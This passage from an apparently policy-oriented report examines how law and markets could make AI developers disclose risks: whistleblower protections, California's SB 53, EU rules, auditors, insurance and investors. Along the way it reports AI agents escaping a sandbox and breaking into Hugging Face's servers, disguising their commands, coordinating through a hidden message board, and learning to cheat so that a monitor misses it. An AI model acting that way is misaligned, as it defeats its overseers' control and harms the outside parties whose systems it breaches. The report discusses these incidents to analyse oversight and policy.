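| SEC Rule 21F-17 (2011) | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC's staff |
| SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | A breach of that law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A manager with authority over the matter, the state's attorney general or a federal authority |
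| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | People who work for AI developers | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Managers, regulators or Congress |

Congress passed section 806 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court made section 806 cases easier to win. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, had complained that traders were pressing him to slant research he had to certify as independent. UBS dismissed him soon afterward. The Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. An employee need only show that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

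That rule would be useful in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company gives one reason and the employees suspect another. But OpenAI is private, so section 806 generally won't cover its staff until it lists its shares. Anthropic's employees gained this protection only in November 2026. The protection can also be slow. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, and in February 2025 an appeals court threw out his jury award of about $900,000 for a second time because of how the judge had instructed the jury.

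Dodd-Frank offers more money. Employees who win a retaliation case can collect double their lost pay, and people whose information leads to a large penalty can receive 10% to 30% of it. The law also covers private companies, because they too can defraud investors. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had complained to senior managers at a real estate company, which dismissed him before he contacted the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him. An AI researcher who raises a problem with a manager first, as most companies would want, takes the same risk.

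SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC used it to fine Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over the agreements it gave departing employees. Whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the same rule. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so OpenAI could have rewritten its exit agreement to allow reports to the SEC and still have barred Kokotajlo from criticizing it to reporters or the public.

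### When the danger breaks no law

Most of these rules protect people who report violations. No federal law limits how likely an AI model may be to escape its developer's control, so an employee who thinks the chance is far too high has no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee for telling a government agency beforehand. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" even when nothing illegal has occurred, but the rule doesn't extend to private companies. Most states protect only reports of violations, though New York is an exception.

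One reason for the restriction is that a court can decide fairly easily whether an employee had grounds to believe that a company was breaking a particular law. If the law protected reports of any serious danger, judges would have to assess technical forecasts on which experts disagree, and an employee who had lost an ordinary argument about a product might claim protection. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report such dangers, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But courts are usually more familiar with dangers at a government agency than with the dangers of an AI model that nobody has built yet.

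Employees of AI developers can sometimes use securities law to report a danger as a violation. If a developer tells investors that its models are safe while its own tests show otherwise, it may be deceiving them, and an employee can report that to the SEC. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI might pose existential risks, so an employee who reports the same risk is not reporting a fraud. More open disclosure to investors therefore weakens employees' protection when they report the disclosed danger as securities fraud.

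SB 53 covers dangers that break no law if they pose a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A report that an agent might break into one company's servers would probably not meet that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers who qualify and weakened the safeguards. The largest developers must, however, give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

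SB 53 would have done little for the people in the recent AI cases. Coxon trained models and did not manage their risks, so he probably did not qualify for protection, and the law does not cover statements to the public. Hubinger's job fits the law better, but he also spoke publicly, on X. The three OpenAI researchers worked on safety and may well have qualified, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR or to researchers at other companies, who are neither managers nor government authorities. The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for telling their superiors about a catastrophic risk.

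The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would lower the threshold for protection. It would cover employees who reasonably believe that there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with added protection for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the proposal the strongest available.

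That act would protect a researcher who reported a danger to a regulator, even if the company had broken no law. It would not protect a public post like Coxon's or Hubinger's, because it covers only reports to officials and managers. Investors would therefore learn of the danger only if the regulator or the company published it.

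## Arrangements that could make candor cheaper

When a developer volunteers bad news, investors learn the news and also wonder why its managers chose to release it. In the invented case of the delayed AI model, part of the $3 penalty came from investors' suspicion that managers who admit to one delay know of others. If the law made every developer report its delays on the same form, investors could infer much less about its managers from an admission. The delay itself would still cost the company $7 a share, so some managers would try to hide it, and the law would work only if somebody could catch them.

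Compulsory reporting also protects a candid developer from losing customers or capital to a rival that discloses less. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its leaders had opposed a stricter bill two years earlier. They may have changed their minds about the danger, but OpenAI had also just disclosed a break-in by its own agents, and tougher rules would make its competitors disclose similar incidents.

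### What California makes developers report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires these large developers to report four kinds of information:

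| What the developer reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework for managing catastrophic risk | At all times, with any major change published within 30 days | The public |
| Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | When it releases a new model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
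| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office, or the police or another suitable authority in an emergency |

California's public records law does not cover incident reports or internal-use assessments. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only combined, anonymous information about incidents. A developer can therefore report an incident without its investors hearing about it, which removes the market penalty but leaves investors as poorly informed as before. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

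A developer may black out parts of its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must generally describe and justify each redaction, and keep the full text for five years. In Dye's model, managers can stay silent because investors don't know whether they are withholding anything. A labeled redaction shows that something has been withheld, although readers still can't tell whether it is a trade secret or something embarrassing.

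The law had its first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. At a hearing on August 10, state emergency official Jonathan Snow said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

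According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, and some agents disguised the commands they had run. Even so, someone would have had to show that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

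Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum fine per violation from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% fall in OpenAI's October valuation would have cost its shareholders $12.5 billion. A developer that compared only those sums would risk the fine for even a small chance of avoiding such a fall.

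The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never searches its logs may never have to report one. Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its models. Under a rule like California's, it could have complied by reporting the break-in within 15 days of noticing it.

### A ban on false reassurance

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. The ban also applies outside formal reports, and the state can enforce it without finding a shareholder who lost money. Suppose an executive privately puts the risk from the company's models at 20% but tells an interviewer that it is 2%. If the share price never reacted, investors would have no losses to recover,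 but California's attorney general might have a case if a dated email showed the higher figure.

The ban may also discourage honest statements. An objection posted alongside *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong is that a company can avoid making a false statement about catastrophe by not discussing it, especially when its view is unpopular. The good-faith exemption should reassure most honest speakers, but it covers only statements that are also reasonable, and few lawyers would want to argue in court about whether 20% was a reasonable estimate. Developers must still publish a risk summary with each new model, but they can decline to discuss the subject in interviews.

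State officials want to close some of SB 53's other gaps. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes November recommendations for wider incident reporting, state-written safety standards, and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois.

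*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The Hugging Face break-in gave lawmakers such evidence by showing what their definition of an incident had missed. But they learned of the break-in from the two companies involved, and SB 53 had not required either to disclose it.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began in August 2025, but enforcement was delayed by a year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the EU's AI Office can now enforce them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide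 annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of the roughly $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be nearly $1 billion, about 1,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code requires it to track, document and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission publishes general purpose AI code of practice* gives the reporting deadline as two to fifteen days, depending on severity. The Code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have fitted the Code's definition better than California's. But the reports go to the AI Office, so European investors don't see them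 either.

The Code also asks developers to model their risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what those methods are. Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of a reactor accident since the 1970s by breaking it into smaller failures. If a pump fails once in 1,000 years and its backup fails to start one time in 100, both will fail about once in 100,000 years, provided that the failures are independent. (These numbers are invented.)

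That method works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail. AI models can fail in ways nobody has thought of, and a model that evades one monitor may well evade the backup. If a regulator ordered every developer to publish a probability of catastrophe, each could choose assumptions that produced a low one. Mandatory disclosure therefore works better for incidents and test results than for the estimates that executives may be most reluctant to share.

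### What happened when mines had to tell investors about safety

The best evidence that reporting to investors can make people safer comes from mining. After an explosion killed 29 West Virginia coal miners in April 2010, Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. These owners also had to notify investors within four business days when an inspector found an imminent danger. A federal agency already published the same records on its website, so the law changed only where investors would see them.

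Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the disclosure rule took effect. This helps separate the rule's effect from changes that affected all mines, such as stricter inspections. Relative to the other mines, safety citations at the mines covered by the rule fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per hour of labor fell by about 0.9%, probably because miners took more care.

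Investors also reacted to facts that were already public. Share prices fell after companies announced imminent-danger orders, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Mine owners could not avoid that loss by staying silent, so they had a stronger reason to prevent the danger. When disclosure is mandatory, a market penalty that would otherwise encourage companies to hide risks can encourage them to reduce those risks.

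Something other than the reporting rule may have affected the larger, listed mining companies after the explosion, although Christensen and colleagues tested for this and still favored the rule as the explanation. Applying the result to AI is harder because government inspectors write mine-safety citations, whereas AI developers decide for themselves whether an event counts as an incident and how to describe it. US policy may also be moving away from requiring disclosure, since the SEC's May proposal would let newly listed developers omit risk factors from their annual reports.

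### Confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for reporting safety problems, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the program in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots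 with another violation in the past five years.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. They evidently trust the system, but the total doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons at once.

A similar system for AI would keep bad news from both investors and rivals. In Ding's model, a confidential channel can reduce risk where a subsidy for public warnings would only make competitors speed up. But anonymity would be hard to preserve because the United States has only six leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. If a report described 1,200 agents coordinating an attack through a hidden message board, people in the industry could probably guess which company's agents they were.

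Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, also recommends reporting near misses to an independent body, and cites aviation as a precedent. His mathematical model concerns AI models in training, not companies. It shows that when developers penalize a model for cheating that a monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The developer then sees fewer violations and may mislead investors by sincerely reporting that it has fixed the problem. Hochberg therefore wants developers to report what they changed, whether that removed the cause or only penalized the behavior, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result.

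Some companies may use confidential reports to hide negligence. A developer could run a test with poor safeguards, report the resulting accident promptly and claim immunity. The aviation rules limit this by excluding accidents and repeat offenders. An AI law could go further and protect only the report itself, so that victims could still sue over the same facts using other evidence. Even so, investors would not know about a pattern of near misses that would matter to a careful buyer of the shares.

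Other proposals would protect the outsiders who look for problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports safe harbors for outside evaluators. Unlike the 1995 safe harbor for forecasts, or Atkins's idea of protecting companies that leave out widely publicized risks, these protections would make a developer that hides a flaw more likely to be caught, because more outsiders could look for it.

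### Evaluators inside the companies

Investors can't check most of what a developer tells them about danger, but an evaluator with access to the company's records can check some of it. The evaluator can confirm that the developer ran a test, and can read the full result and judge whether the public summary is fair. A developer with good safeguards can then show that it has them, and investors have reason to be suspicious of one that keeps evaluators out.

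In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the six staff members' reports, though it can require narrow redactions, whereas it could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

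In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal just before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

A bank can't send its examiners away, while evaluators such as METR depend on the AI developer's continued cooperation. But bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, partly because bad news could start a run on the bank. METR can publish its findings, which makes its work more useful to investors.

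Limits on an outside investigation can exclude what investors most need to know. Mission Local reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the problem. Their report contains a lot about what the agents did, but little about what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

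Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

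Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

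California is moving partly in that direction with two recent laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. But a pollution auditor measures something with an agreed unit and a legal limit, and AI auditors have neither for the chance that a model will escape control.

### Founders whom shareholders can't remove

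A manager whom shareholders can't fire has less to fear from a fall in the share price. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, its founders' voting majority, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust all weaken shareholders' power over the company.

Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders. Anthropic is one, so its directors could cite that duty if shareholders sued them for publishing a costly warning. The public can do little under the same law if directors hide a danger, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as xAI did in 2024.

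The trust is more of a check on the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the directors they elect could in principle dismiss an executive who concealed a danger. But as Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that directors may struggle to dismiss an executive when staff and investors would lose money.

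The control that lets founders be candid also lets them hide bad news. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes at Facebook when the company described the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk, although it already knew Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Shareholders who can't replace a founder can punish concealment only by selling their shares.

Research on takeovers gives some reason to think that protecting managers from shareholders can make them more candid. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American states passed laws that protected managers from dissatisfied shareholders by making hostile takeovers harder. Armstrong, Balakrishnan and Cohen (2012), in *Corporate governance and the information environment*, found that companies' financial statements became more informative afterward. The improvement came from the companies most likely to need to sell shares, which suggests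 that protected managers disclose more when they still have to win over investors. AI developers also need capital, but the study measured financial reporting, which auditors check. Voting control is more likely to encourage candor about dangers that investors can't check if outside evaluators can also see the evidence.

### What insurers could ask for

An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a strong reason to ask about the risks. A developer that wants coverage has to answer truthfully, because the insurer may refuse to pay if the developer hid something important. Candor may also save the developer money, since good safeguards can earn it a lower premium.

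Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Coverage makes it less careful and raises the chance to 2.5%, but the insurer's inspections lower it to 1.5%. Expected damage then falls from $20 million a year to $15 million. Without inspections, it would rise to $25 million.

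Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but market pressure does much less to protect other people, and the company may not have enough money to compensate them. He doubts that suitable insurance will appear by itself. He favors requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund the research.

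In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and would want to know how careful the others were. Developers could then have to disclose information that none would volunteer, but rivals might also learn one another's secrets, and the public might not hear any of it. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged policyholders to hide information.

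Insurers can also cover only limited losses. Anthropic has told investors that the whole industry might be unable to pay for a catastrophic AI incident, and an insurance policy against extinction would be useless, as would a warranty.

### What investors could ask for

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want investors, customers and auditors, as well as insurers, to demand standardized information about AI risks. They use a simple formula for what an investment is worth to someone who dislikes uncertainty:

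Risk-adjusted value = *E* − *λσ*

*E* is the expected return, *σ* is how widely the possible returns vary, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Disclosing a danger may lower *E*, but it can also lower *σ* by ruling out worse possibilities. In this invented example, disclosure reduces *E* from 100 to 97 and *σ* from 30 to 20:

| Investor's dislike of uncertainty (*λ*) | Value if the company stays silent | Value if it discloses |
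|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 95 |

The cautious investor pays more for the candid company than the bold one does. Tomei and colleagues point out that *λ* is low when investors are excited about AI, so demand for candor is likely to be weakest during a boom, when developers are raising the most money. The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it.

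Shareholders can ask for disclosure directly. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a listed company generally has to put a qualifying shareholder's proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. In 2024, proposals for more transparency about AI won about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Neither passed, and such votes are usually advisory, but a large minority can still push managers to publish more.

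In September 2026 the SEC proposed to end that federal rule, which would leave shareholders to rely on state law and each company's own rules. The change would have little effect on vote outcomes at Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, where founders can defeat almost any proposal. It would matter more at Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote and other shareholders could win.
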